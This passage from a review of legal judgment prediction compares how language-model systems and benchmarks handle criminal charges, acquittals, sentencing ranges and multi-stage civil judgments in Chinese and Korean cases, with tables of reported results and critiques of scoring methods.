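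If a court convicts a man of theft and fraud and the model names only theft, ChJGBench counts one correct charge and one missing charge, which gives an F1 of 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. A test that requires the complete answer gives 0. Yang and colleagues use this stricter standard to sort their agent's attempts into successes and failures.

The low scores on LawBench remain partly unexplained. Seven of the eight models score 14 to 29 points higher on LawBench's article task than on its charge task. On the balanced CAIL2018 cases, the gap is only 2.4 points for Qwen-Max and 4.0 for Qwen3-8B, as one would expect if naming the charge depends mostly on finding the article. LawBench may be strict about the wording of a charge, or its charge questions may more often involve several crimes. Hu, Xiao and colleagues report no error analysis that would distinguish between these explanations.

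The balanced CAIL2018 score is the most informative of the four for a lawyer with an unfamiliar case, because the test covers many offences and the model works from the facts alone. On this test, a large general model without search names the wrong charge in nearly one case in four.

### Comparing the candidates

A model that has chosen fraud can write a convincing argument for it, because the phone case does contain a trick and a handover. The problem appears only if the model also checks the facts against theft. Several systems therefore make the model compare rival charges before choosing one.

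The idea is older than today's language models. LADAN, a classifier from 2020, was already an attempt to separate articles that are easy to confuse. ADAPT, which Chenlong Deng and three co-authors published in 2024, applied the idea to language models. Its name stands for Ask, Discriminate, Predict:

1. **Ask.** The model breaks the facts down by asking questions about them. In the phone case it would ask who held the phone, why the woman handed it over, and whether she expected it back at once.
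2. **Discriminate.** The model compares the charges that might apply. It would find that theft and fraud both fit the loss of the phone, but that fraud also needs a victim who meant to give it up.
3. **Predict.** The model chooses the charge and completes the judgment.

The second step makes the model look for the fact that distinguishes the candidate charges. If the description does not say why the woman handed over the phone, the comparison should at least reveal that omission.

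Later systems differ mainly in where the candidate charges and the arguments come from. PLJP uses small trained models to propose candidates and find similar decided cases, then has a language model choose the charge. GLARE, from the same university group as ADAPT, takes its candidates from the code and from decided cases. Hou and colleagues also describe systems in which several copies of a model act out a court debate.

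Yang and colleagues ran several of these methods with the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on their balanced CAIL2018 cases. The table gives their results for charges, with two other models for comparison.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 56.9 | 34.6 |
| With four legal search tools | 58.2 | 35.3 |
| With Search-o1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| With PLJP | 69.0 | 59.9 |
| With GLARE | 76.1 | 68.2 |
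| Qwen-Max alone | 76.4 | 67.9 |
| BERT | 76.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on successful searches | 76.6 | 68.5 |
| The fine-tuned model, after practice rewarded for final answers | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| LegalEvolver | 79.4 | 71.9 |

Search tools alone added about one point. GLARE added 19 points without further training, which brought the model level with the much larger Qwen-Max. As with articles, the similar cases probably account for much of this gain.

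LegalEvolver, which trains the agent to write better search queries, reached 79.4 per cent, three points above BERT and Qwen-Max. Most of its improvement over the untrained model again came from ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding good queries added 1.2 points over training that rewarded only final answers. On the cases with several defendants, LegalEvolver scored 84.4 per cent, five points above BERT but only 1.1 above Qwen-Max, which had neither search nor legal fine-tuning.

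Yang and colleagues also had three language models rate the queries on 300 cases from each dataset. One of the four criteria was whether the queries looked for evidence on competing interpretations, and LegalEvolver had the highest rating.

### When no crime was committed

All these systems choose among crimes, but a court can also acquit. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) gives a second example involving a phone, in which a person takes one without intending to keep it. The person is innocent because the mental element of the crime is missing, although all the other elements are present.

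To test whether models would detect such a gap, the researchers took descriptions of real crimes and deleted every sentence about one element. Under the presumption of innocence, a model should then stop convicting. Every model they tested kept its original charge most of the time. Lawformer, a model trained on Chinese legal documents, gave innocence a higher probability after the deletions, but usually not high enough to change the verdict.

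Models cannot learn otherwise from the usual datasets. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them, including CAIL2018, and found that none had a "not guilty" label. The datasets consist of published cases that ended in conviction. ChJGBench has a similar gap in its marking, because a draft that convicts a defendant of nothing gets 0 on charges for that defendant. Cases that prosecutors drop before trial never become judgments, and *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) studies the prediction of prosecutors' decisions.

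Zhang and colleagues made their own innocent defendants. They took three existing datasets, picked half of the cases at random and had a language model rewrite them so that the defendant was no longer guilty. The reason could lie at any of three levels, which German and Japanese criminal lawyers examine in order:

- **The elements of the offence.** Illegal logging requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so the model changed the amount to 3.
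- **Unlawfulness.** The act meets the elements, but the defendant had a justification, such as self-defence or necessity. Someone who grabs a phone to call an ambulance might have one.
- **Culpability.** The defendant cannot be held responsible, for example because he is ten years old or was severely mentally ill at the time.

Five annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases in five rounds and corrected the errors they found. However, Zhang and colleagues also count defendants who are deaf, mute or blind as not guilty. Article 19 of the Criminal Law allows a court to reduce or waive the punishment of an offender who is blind or both deaf and mute, but it does not make that person innocent. By the proportions they give, this affects about one in fifteen of the cases labelled innocent, and a model that convicts in such a case is legally correct.

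Zhang and colleagues tested three legal models. The best, DISC-LawLLM, named the right charge for 61.07 per cent of the guilty defendants but acquitted none of the innocent ones. The general model Qwen2-7B did no better overall when asked only for a verdict. They then had it answer three questions, one for each level, and convict only if it found no justification and no lack of responsibility. They also fine-tuned it on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants.

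| Method | CAIL2018 cases (560) | ELAM cases (500) | LeCaRD cases (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-LawLLM | 30.5 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, asked directly | 29.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, told to consider innocence | 35.2 | 27.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, three questions | 50.7 | 38.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned, one question | 82.7 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned, three questions | 87.0 | 68.0 | 56.3 |
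| "Not guilty" every time | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, where a conviction counts only if the charge is also right. Half the defendants are innocent, so a program that acquits everyone scores 50%, as the last row shows. Before fine-tuning, the three questions only raised Qwen2-7B's score to that same level. The fine-tuned model did well on cases like those in its training, but it got only 45 of the 80 LeCaRD cases right, and acquitting everyone would have got 40.

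After fine-tuning, the three questions matter more than the overall scores suggest. Cases of justification and cases of missing responsibility each make up a tenth of the test. Accuracy on the CAIL2018 cases fell by 9.1 points without the question on responsibility, and by another 8.6 without the question on justification. The model therefore seems to recognize nearly all such cases when asked the relevant question and very few otherwise. They may also be easy to recognize, because the rewriting inserts an explicit reason for innocence into a story that otherwise describes a crime.

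Real acquittals rarely come with such a clear signal. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 South Korean acquittals. A model fine-tuned on the artificial Chinese acquittals predicted a conviction in 82.93 per cent of these cases. Jeong and Lee conclude that it had learned the artificial clues and not the law. The change of country and legal system may also have lowered its accuracy.

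Their own system uses no further training. One copy of a language model acts as the judge and considers the three levels in order. At each level it gives a provisional answer, another copy argues against that answer as the defence lawyer, and the judge decides again. The process stops as soon as the judge finds a ground for acquittal. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the system convicted 16.69 per cent of the Korean defendants, compared with 42.95 per cent for a method in which copies of the model debate without fixed roles.

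These figures cover only innocent people, so a program that acquits everyone would score a perfect 0. In the Chinese test, Jeong and Lee added the parts of their system one at a time, and their results show the loss of accuracy on guilty defendants. The table gives these results as conviction rates.

| Method | Guilty convicted (%) | Innocent convicted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 29.6 | 29.6 | 0 |
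| With a list of who did what to whom, and with what intent | 78.2 | 56.1 | 22 |
| With the three levels | 21.8 | 17.9 | 4 |
| With the list and the three levels | 96.1 | 53.2 | 43 |
| With the list, the three levels and the lawyer | 66.1 | 10.7 | 55 |

When asked directly, the model convicted guilty and innocent defendants at exactly the same rate, so its verdicts were unrelated to guilt. It also did not convict readily, which does not fit the view that language models simply accept the prosecution's case. The most structured version without the lawyer convicted nearly all the guilty but also more than half of the innocent. Adding the lawyer cut wrongful convictions by four fifths, but the model then acquitted a third of the guilty.

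Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes the model readier to acquit, not as an aid to reasoning. The last column also suggests some real improvement, since the gap between the two conviction rates grew from 43 to 55 points. Their system is still limited to the facts it receives. If a court acquits because a witness was unreliable, a model given only the prosecution's account cannot detect this.

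Whether adding the lawyer is worthwhile depends on the share of defendants who are innocent, which is half in this test. If only 10 of 1,000 were innocent and the error rates stayed the same, the model without the lawyer would convict about 5 innocent people and acquit 39 guilty ones. With the lawyer, it would convict 1 innocent person and acquit 336 guilty ones, freeing about 70 more guilty people for each innocent person saved. Jeong and Lee begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, adding the lawyer is justified only if more than about one defendant in fifteen is innocent.

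## Setting the sentence

A court can deduce a range of punishment from the rule and the facts, but it has to choose the number of months within that range, as the case of Zhu, the lookout, showed.

### From a range to a number

The Supreme People's Court has published sentencing guidelines that divide the choice into three steps, as Shen, Liu and colleagues explain in *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*:

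1. The judge picks the range from the basic facts of the crime.
2. Within that range, the judge sets a rough sentence from the facts of the crime and its essential circumstances.
3. The judge adjusts the rough sentence for the remaining circumstances.

Only the first step resembles a syllogism, and even that step may need a rule from outside the code. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Deng, who cheated a buyer in Hunan Province out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. Article 266 allows up to three years for a "large" fraud and three to ten years for a "huge" one, but it doesn't set the amount that separates them. The Hunan court's own rules treat 50,000 yuan as huge. Deng confessed, repaid the victim and was forgiven by him, and the court gave him three years, the bottom of the higher range.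 In a province with a higher threshold, three years would have been the maximum.

The second and third steps leave courts more discretion. Suppose a man steals goods worth 20,000 yuan, which falls in the lowest range of Article 264. He confesses after his arrest, and he had finished an earlier prison term two years before. The law requires a heavier punishment for a repeat offender of this kind and allows a lighter one for a confession, both within the range. The table shows how three courts might decide. The figures are illustrative, not the official limits, and each court adds its two percentages together before applying them.

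| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for a basic theft | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Added for the amount stolen | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| Rough sentence | 18 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| Repeat offending | +20% | +20% | +30% |
| Confession | −20% | −10% | −5% |
| Final sentence | 18 months | 22 months | 30 months |

All three courts found the same facts, applied the same articles, made no error of logic and stayed below the maximum of 36 months, yet Court C's sentence is two thirds longer than Court A's.

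A model can also go wrong before the arithmetic. If it overlooked the earlier prison term, Court B's method would give 18 months instead of 22. This mistake is realistic, as Hu and colleagues report that six general models released in 2025 scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on ChJGBench for spotting mitigating circumstances, but only 0.67 to 0.77 for deciding whether the defendant was a repeat offender.

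### When only the recorded term counts

The best system predicts the correct prison term in about one in five of Yang and colleagues' balanced CAIL2018 cases and about one in four of their CMDL cases with several defendants.

| System | CAIL2018: accuracy (%) | CAIL2018: macro-F1 | CMDL: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with four legal search tools | 10.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
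| GLARE, using Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| BERT | 19.2 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on successful searches | 20.0 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| PLJP, using Qwen3-8B | 20.1 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| The fine-tuned model, after practice rewarded for final answers | 21.2 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| LegalEvolver | 22.1 | 21.0 | 25.6 |

Yang and colleagues count a term as correct if it equals the one on record, which could mean comparing months or ranges of months. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024), the paper that introduced ADAPT and shares an author with LegalEvolver, sorted terms into 11 ranges. The scores here suggest a comparison of months, because GLM-4-32B was right 3.6 per cent of the time, and picking one of 11 ranges at random would be right 9 per cent of the time. They don't settle the question, since a model that is consistently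 too harsh or too lenient could also do worse than chance. If the comparison is in months, then when the court imposed 22 months, a prediction of 23 is scored as wrong, just as a prediction of 90 is.

The systems in the table fall into two groups. Those that have not learned from the sentences imposed in decided cases score around 10 per cent or less, even the large Qwen-Max. Those that have score about 20 per cent, whatever their design. PLJP belongs to the second group because it takes its candidates from small classifiers trained on decided cases. GLARE, which lacks such classifiers, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on charges by 19 points but its accuracy on prison terms by less than two.

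The sentencing guidelines made little difference by themselves. With search tools covering the guidelines and past judgments, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning gained 1.5 points on CAIL2018 and lost about one point on CMDL. Fine-tuning doubled its score. A likely explanation is that the model learns the usual sentence for a crime from decided cases, while the guidelines give only a range.

Training LegalEvolver to write queries added 0.9 points over training that rewarded only final answers. That is nine cases in 1,000, too few to show that better queries lead to more accurate sentencing. Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time, but they report those results as averages over articles, charges and terms, so the effect on terms alone is unclear. LegalEvolver differs more clearly from BERT in macro-F1, with 21.0 against 9.8. BERT apparently gets many of its correct answers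 from a few common terms.

The training data show how unstable the models' sentences are. Yang and colleagues collected 9,143 pairs of attempts by the same agent on the same case, one better than the other. In 5,285 of these pairs, both attempts had the right article and charge, but only one had the right term. Some of the attempts chosen for fine-tuning therefore probably matched the recorded term by luck.

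Xiao and colleagues reported much higher accuracies in 2018, from 74.6 to 78.2 per cent for three simple classifiers predicting prison terms. However, those cases had the natural mix of crimes, and macro-recall was only 24.5 to 46.1 per cent.

### When closeness counts

LawBench has no threshold at which a predicted term becomes correct, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out. It measures the distance between the logarithms of the two terms. With both terms in months, the formula that Hu and colleagues give is

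d = |ln(predicted term + 1) − ln(actual term + 1)|

score = 1 − (average of d) / ln 216

The added 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a term is zero months. If the scoring program finds no length of time in an answer, it sets d to ln 216 (about 5.38), where 216 is the number of months in 18 years, so the answer scores zero. The test leaves out death sentences and life imprisonment.

The difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the numbers, so an error of two years lowers the score a lot for a short sentence and only a little for a long one. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) says the stepped score in the CAIL2018 competition is based on the same logarithmic distance. The table compares the scores that these two tests and ChJGBench give to a prediction two years too high.

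| Actual term | Predicted term | LawBench | CAIL2018 competition | ChJGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 months | 0.72 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 12 months | 36 months | 0.81 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 36 months | 60 months | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 60 months | 84 months | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 120 months | 144 months | 0.97 | 1 | 0.83 |

LawBench gives a score of 0.72 to a prediction of two and a half years when the actual sentence is six months, though a lawyer who made that prediction to a client would be giving very bad advice. The scale is lenient because the score reaches zero only when the prediction is wrong by a factor of 216. A program that answered "12 months" to every question would score at least 0.78 on every case with a term between 3 and 36 months.

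The results that Hu and colleagues report on LawBench need to be read with that in mind.

| Model | Kind | LawBench, prison terms | ChJGBench, prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 0.891 | 0.740 |
| Grok-4 | General | 0.885 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.883 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-235B | General | 0.857 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.822 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | General | 0.807 | 0.602 |
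| WisdomInterrogatory | Legal | 0.804 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.775 | 0.751 |

DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.891 corresponds to an average d of 0.59, so its typical prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. For a 36-month sentence, that would mean predicting about 20 or 65 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.775 corresponds to a factor of more than three, although a few answers without a readable term could also have lowered its average.

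WisdomInterrogatory is a legal model built on Baichuan-7B, a small general model from 2023. It scores 0.804 on prison terms, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.33 on LawBench's article task, where Claude scores 0.82. The prison-term questions include the charge and the article number, so a model with little legal knowledge can still get fairly close by giving a typical sentence for the crime.

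Giving a model the full text of the article does not seem to help it set the sentence. In LawBench's original tests, GPT-4 scored 0.826 when the question gave only the article's number and 0.819 when it gave the full text. This is what one would expect if the article sets the sentencing range and the hard part is choosing a sentence within it.

The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-5.1 comes third on LawBench and sixth on ChJGBench, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes fifth on LawBench and first on ChJGBench, so these figures don't show which of the two is better at sentencing. Every general model in the table does worse on fines than on prison terms, and the best score for fines on ChJGBench is 0.611.

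The 2018 competition used a stricter scale, and the best team in the results from Zhong and colleagues scored 77.70 out of 100 on prison terms. The team worked without a modern language model but had 1.7 million decided cases to train on.

### Searching for local rules

The system that Chen and colleagues built, MSR², starts from the observation that the rules on sentencing are scattered. Deng's case needed Article 266, the Hunan threshold for a huge fraud and some idea of how much a confession and the victim's forgiveness are worth. MSR² therefore has four collections to search:

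- 51,784 provisions of statutes
- about 1,200 law books, cut into 780,035 passages
- 10.7 million criminal judgments
- 200 sentencing guidelines from provinces and cities

The model, a version of Qwen3-8B, first writes a short analysis of the facts and lists the factors that affect the sentence. When it lacks information, it writes a query and names the collection to search. It reads the three best results, continues its reasoning and gives a single term. Chen and colleagues then sort that term into one of ten ranges to compare it with classifiers' answers.

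They trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts. If the predicted term falls in the right range, O is 1, and otherwise it is 0. P is a mark between 0 and 1 that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gives to the list of sentencing factors. The reward is

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

The second part is there because a model can reach the right range by accident. With O alone, training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky answer.

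The table gives results on about 8,200 cases from CAIL2018, each with a single charge, and on 1,698 cases from another collection, CJO22, that were not used in training.

| System | CAIL2018: accuracy (%) | CAIL2018: macro-F1 | CJO22: accuracy (%) | CJO22: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 20.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with the four collections | 28.2 | 18.7 | 29.0 | 21.0 |
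| Qwen3-235B, answering directly | 38.1 | 26.8 | 37.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 41.8 | 22.3 | 37.6 | 19.9 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 42.1 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 20.0 |
| BERT | 42.3 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 16.5 |
| MSR² | 46.2 | 28.8 | 44.3 | 28.1 |

MSR² leads on every measure, but on CAIL2018 it is only about four points more accurate than a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. The lead is larger on CJO22, where the classifiers lose about nine points and MSR² loses two. The classifiers seem to depend more on patterns specific to their training collection. Chen and colleagues say they inspected the 10.7 million judgments and the other sources to keep the test cases out, which is important because a copy of the judgment would contain the answer.

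To measure what each part contributes, the researchers trained two reduced versions of the system and tested all three on CJO22. After 140 training steps, the full system was right in 38.4 per cent of cases, compared with 36.2 per cent without the mark for sentencing factors and 35.1 per cent with statutes as the only collection. Each part therefore added two or three points after training, whereas the extra collections had added less than one point before it. These gains do not account for the final result, since the full system reaches 44.3 per cent in the main table. Its macro-F1 also fell from 26.1 at step 80 to 24.4 at step 140 while its accuracy rose, which suggests that some of the later gain came from favouring common sentence ranges.

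Deng's case shows how local rules can help a model predict a sentence. MSR² found the Hunan guideline, concluded that 50,000 yuan was a huge amount and predicted three years, the sentence the court had imposed. PLJP also cited Article 266, but missed the threshold and recommended one to two years, outside the range the court had to use. A lawyer could check MSR²'s reasoning line by line. However, Chen and colleagues chose this example themselves, and more than half of MSR²'s answers fall in the wrong range.

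### Leaving the range to written rules

Shen and colleagues at Renmin University object to tests that ask for a sentence exact to the month, because judges do not decide that way. Their framework automates only the first of three steps, choosing the sentencing range, and only for one crime, causing a traffic accident under Article 133.

Legal experts listed 19 facts that matter for this crime, including the number of people killed or seriously injured, the driver's share of responsibility, whether he had been drinking, whether he fled and whether his flight caused a death. They then connected these facts with "and" and "or" in a diagram that leads to one of three sentencing ranges: under three years, three to seven years, or more than seven. A language model reads the case and identifies which of the 19 facts are present. A program then follows the diagram to a range, so the model needs no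 legal knowledge.

A model that relies on its memory can easily miss a sentencing range. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the content of Article 133, its answer left out drivers who flee, and therefore also the range above seven years.

Ten models were tested on 3,000 judgments from after 2021. The models answered from the facts alone, with a summary of the relevant law in the question, or as part of the framework.

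| Model | Facts alone (%) | With the law (%) | With the framework (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.0 | 84.5 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4 | 47.9 | 38.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.4 | 38.2 | 80.0 |

These percentages are far better than those for MSR², but 2,468 of the 3,000 sentences were under three years, so a program that always chose the lowest range would be right 82.3 per cent of the time. Seven of the ten models scored below that when given only the facts. The framework raised nine of the ten above 82.3 per cent.

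The gain depends on the model. GPT-4o improved by 27 points over answering from the facts alone. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as good without the diagram once the question included the law, with a difference of about one case in 3,000. For a model that strong, the diagram's main benefit is showing the reader which of the 19 facts led to the range. Only six judgments had a sentence above seven years, too few to show whether the framework handles the most serious cases.

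Traffic accidents also suit this method unusually well, because deaths, injuries and sums of money can be counted. By contrast, Chen and colleagues note that whether a theft was pickpocketing depends on whether the place was public and whether the victim was carrying the property. Experts would have to draw a new diagram for each crime and revise it when the law changed. Even a correct answer of under three years, the most common outcome, leaves the court to choose among all the sentences in the table of the three courts.

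### How predictable a sentence can be

*RLJP* (2025), which adds rules in formal logic to a language model, also found prison terms much harder to predict than articles and charges. It conjectures that the complexity of sentencing and the subjective judgment of judges may be responsible. If judges would give different sentences for the same file, no model could match all of them, which would limit every score in this section.

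The three courts in the theft case show how large the effect could be. Suppose each court is equally likely to hear the case, and a model knows how all three would decide. If the test demands the exact month, the model can be right only a third of the time. If the test uses ranges, including one from one to two years, the model can choose that range and be right two-thirds of the time. On LawBench, its best answer is the middle sentence, 22 months, which would earn 0.97 on average. The differences between these scores come only from the marking rules.

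The general case follows from a short calculation. For one file, let *p* be the share of judges who would choose a given range. The best possible prediction is the range with the largest *p*. Two judges picked at random would agree with probability A, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares, Σp². Since the shares add up to 1, it follows that

A ≤ largest p ≤ √A

and the same limits hold for averages over many files. If two judges would choose the same range for 40 per cent of files, the highest score a model could reach lies between 40 and 63 per cent, and the 46 per cent of MSR² might already be close to it. If judges would agree on 70 per cent of files, the ceiling lies between 70 and 84 per cent, and MSR² would have a long way to go.

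Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measure how often judges agree on a sentence. They compare each prediction with the sentence one court imposed, so a mismatch could reflect either a model's mistake or a difference between judges. Researchers could measure agreement by giving the same 200 case files to several judges who do not know the outcome and counting how often two of them choose the same range. This would cost little compared with building a benchmark, and every later model score could be compared with the result.

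The closest these papers come to such a measurement is for an earlier step. Chen and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate the model's lists of sentencing factors for 200 cases on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation between the experts was 0.64, so they agreed broadly on which lists were good but differed a fair amount on individual cases. Their ratings did not cover the later step of turning the factors into months.

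Some sentencing differences between courts come from the rules. A fraud of 50,000 yuan, for example, can fall into different penalty ranges in two provinces because their thresholds differ. A model can learn these differences if the case file names the province and the model has the local guideline, so they do not lower the highest accuracy it can reach. A judge's personal severity does lower it, unless the model also knows who the judge is.

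Missing facts lower it as well. A court may know of a previous conviction or a payment to the victim that the description given to the model omits. Two cases can then have identical descriptions but different sentences, even if the judges would have agreed completely on both.

The ceiling also affects how useful a correct prediction is. If Court C is harsher than its neighbours without good reason, a model that correctly predicts its 30-month sentence has predicted an unjustified one. A defence lawyer may want that prediction, but a judge who wants to treat like cases alike needs to know what other courts have done.

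The lawyer and the judge would both find a spread more useful than a single number. If a model answered "between 18 and 30 months, most often around 22", the lawyer would know what to expect and the judge would see that 30 is at the upper end. But the tests described here require one term or one range, so a model that gave an answer like this would lose marks.

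## Whether the conclusion follows from the premises

A model that answers "theft" may have applied the rule on theft to the facts, recognised a familiar kind of story, or repeated the charge from the prosecution's summary. A score for correct charges is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reader has to check which law the model cites, whether its answers are consistent with one another, and how it responds when someone changes the facts.

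### Correct charges with incomplete law

ChJGBench, in which models write the reasoning and ruling of a judgment, scores charges and legal provisions separately. The six recent general models that Hu and colleagues tested score about 0.97 on charges. Their scores on provisions, averaged over criminal, civil and administrative cases, run from 0.43 to 0.64.

| Model | Charges | Provisions, criminal | Provisions, civil | Provisions, administrative | Average for provisions |
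|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.974 | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.974 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.973 | 0.642 | 0.465 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Grok-4 | 0.977 | 0.610 | 0.397 | 0.544 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.970 | 0.687 | 0.232 | 0.542 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.216 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

The first and last columns are not strictly comparable because only criminal cases have charges, while the average for provisions includes civil and administrative cases, where all six models cite the law less accurately. On criminal cases alone, the gap is 23 points for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 37 for Grok-4. Some of that gap exists because a defendant usually has one charge but a judgment cites several provisions. The charge may also appear in the model's input.

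The civil cases show more clearly that models can mostly reach the court's result while citing different law. DeepSeek-R1 has a macro-F1 of 0.78 for whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the plaintiff's claims, but only 0.23 for the provisions it cites. Qwen3-Max has 0.74 and 0.22.

A model may have learned a rule and still get its number wrong, as often happened when Xu and colleagues asked models to recall statutes. Hu and colleagues give credit only if the name of the statute and the article number match. China's Civil Code replaced the separate laws on contracts and torts on 1 January 2021, and the test cases date from 2019 to 2024. A model that cites the code in a dispute decided under the old contract law gets no credit, even if the two rules are almost the same.

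The justification score, which compares a draft's arguments with the court's, fits this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.70 in civil cases, so it often seems to make the court's argument but cite the wrong article. A reader who looked up that article would then find a rule that does not support the argument or was not in force.

### Right on every step at once

Most tests report a separate score for each step, but a judgment is correct only if all its parts are. LegalEvolver, the search agent that Yang and colleagues trained, chose the right article in 82.1 per cent of 1,000 cases, the right charge in 79.4 per cent and the right prison term in 22.1 per cent. It cannot have been right on all three in more than 22.1 per cent of cases, because each of those cases also needs the right term. If the errors were independent, the share would be

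0.821 × 0.794 × 0.221 = 0.144, or about 14 per cent.

The errors are probably not independent, because the article usually fixes the charge and one mistake therefore tends to produce two wrong answers. If the article were right whenever the charge was, and the term were independent of both, the share of cases with all three right would be 0.794 × 0.221, or 17.5 per cent. A wrong charge also makes the right term less likely, which would bring the share closer to its maximum of 22.1 per cent. For cases with several defendants, the share is at most 25.6 per cent, and 18.5 per cent if the errors are independent.

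Yang and colleagues also give LegalEvolver an overall score of 61.5, the average of twelve accuracy and macro-F1 figures. By the strictest count, about three quarters or more of its cases contain at least one error, but a lawyer could easily take the score to mean that it gets about six cases in ten right.

That count uses a strict standard for prison terms. If prison terms are left out, LegalEvolver gets both the article and the charge right in somewhere between 62 and 79 per cent of cases.

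Getting the article, charge and sentence right would not show that the model connected them. A program can do a simple check of the connection without a court decision, by looking up whether the charge belongs to the cited article and whether the prison term lies within that article's range. A draft that cites the article on theft, convicts the defendant of fraud and imposes a term above the maximum contradicts itself, whatever the court decided.

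### Building on earlier answers

In a real case, a mistake at one step becomes a premise for the next. In *JurisBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built the sentencing system MSR², test this on Chinese civil claims from traffic accidents. Their test follows a court through four stages: naming the cause of action, identifying the points in dispute, writing the reasoning and giving the result. They divide the last two stages further, for nine scores in all.

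In the main test, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier stages before it starts each new one. The table gives results for three of the ten models on the simpler cases.

| Stage | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of action | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.556 |
| Points in dispute | 0.684 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| Reasoning: facts | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.927 |
| Reasoning: laws that apply | 0.689 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
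| Reasoning: articles that apply | 0.535 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| Reasoning: full text | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.927 |
| Result, first part | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| Result, second part | 0.693 | 0.710 | 0.480 |
| Result, third part | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| All nine multiplied | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.016 |

All three models do worst on the articles, even though they already have the right facts and cause of action. The full text of the reasoning scores over 0.9, but that score measures similarity of meaning. Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the legally important keywords from the real reasoning appeared in each model's text, and the ten models recovered between 9 and 29 per cent. Their text therefore resembles a court's reasoning in general content but leaves out most of the terms the legal argument depends on.

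Chen and colleagues call the product of the nine scores a joint success rate, and it ranges from 0.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 7.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. But several of the scores measure closeness to a reference text, so their product is not the share of cases that a model handles correctly. A model that scored 0.92 on every stage, which would be excellent by the standards of this table, would have a product of only 0.47.

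In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct worked from their own earlier answers, and a score of zero at any stage ended the case. Of Gemini's cases, 50.6 per cent ended at the points in dispute, while 23.0 per cent of Qwen's ended there and another 37.4 per cent at the facts.

At the last stage, the average product was 7.2 per cent for Gemini and 5.1 per cent for Qwen. These figures look like the ones in the table, but they cover only the cases that reached that stage. According to the published breakdown of where cases ended, that was at most 27 per cent of Gemini's cases and 30 per cent of Qwen's. The average over all cases is therefore at most about 1.9 per cent for Gemini and 1.5 per cent for Qwen. When the models worked from their own answers, their products fell to less than a third of the earlier level.

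Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that spread from one stage to the next. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemini, which got through the first stage with a usable cause of action in about 97 per cent of cases. If half of its cases then scored zero at the second stage, its average there could not have been above 0.48, but in the main test it was 0.684. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, perhaps the choice of cases or the threshold for a zero.

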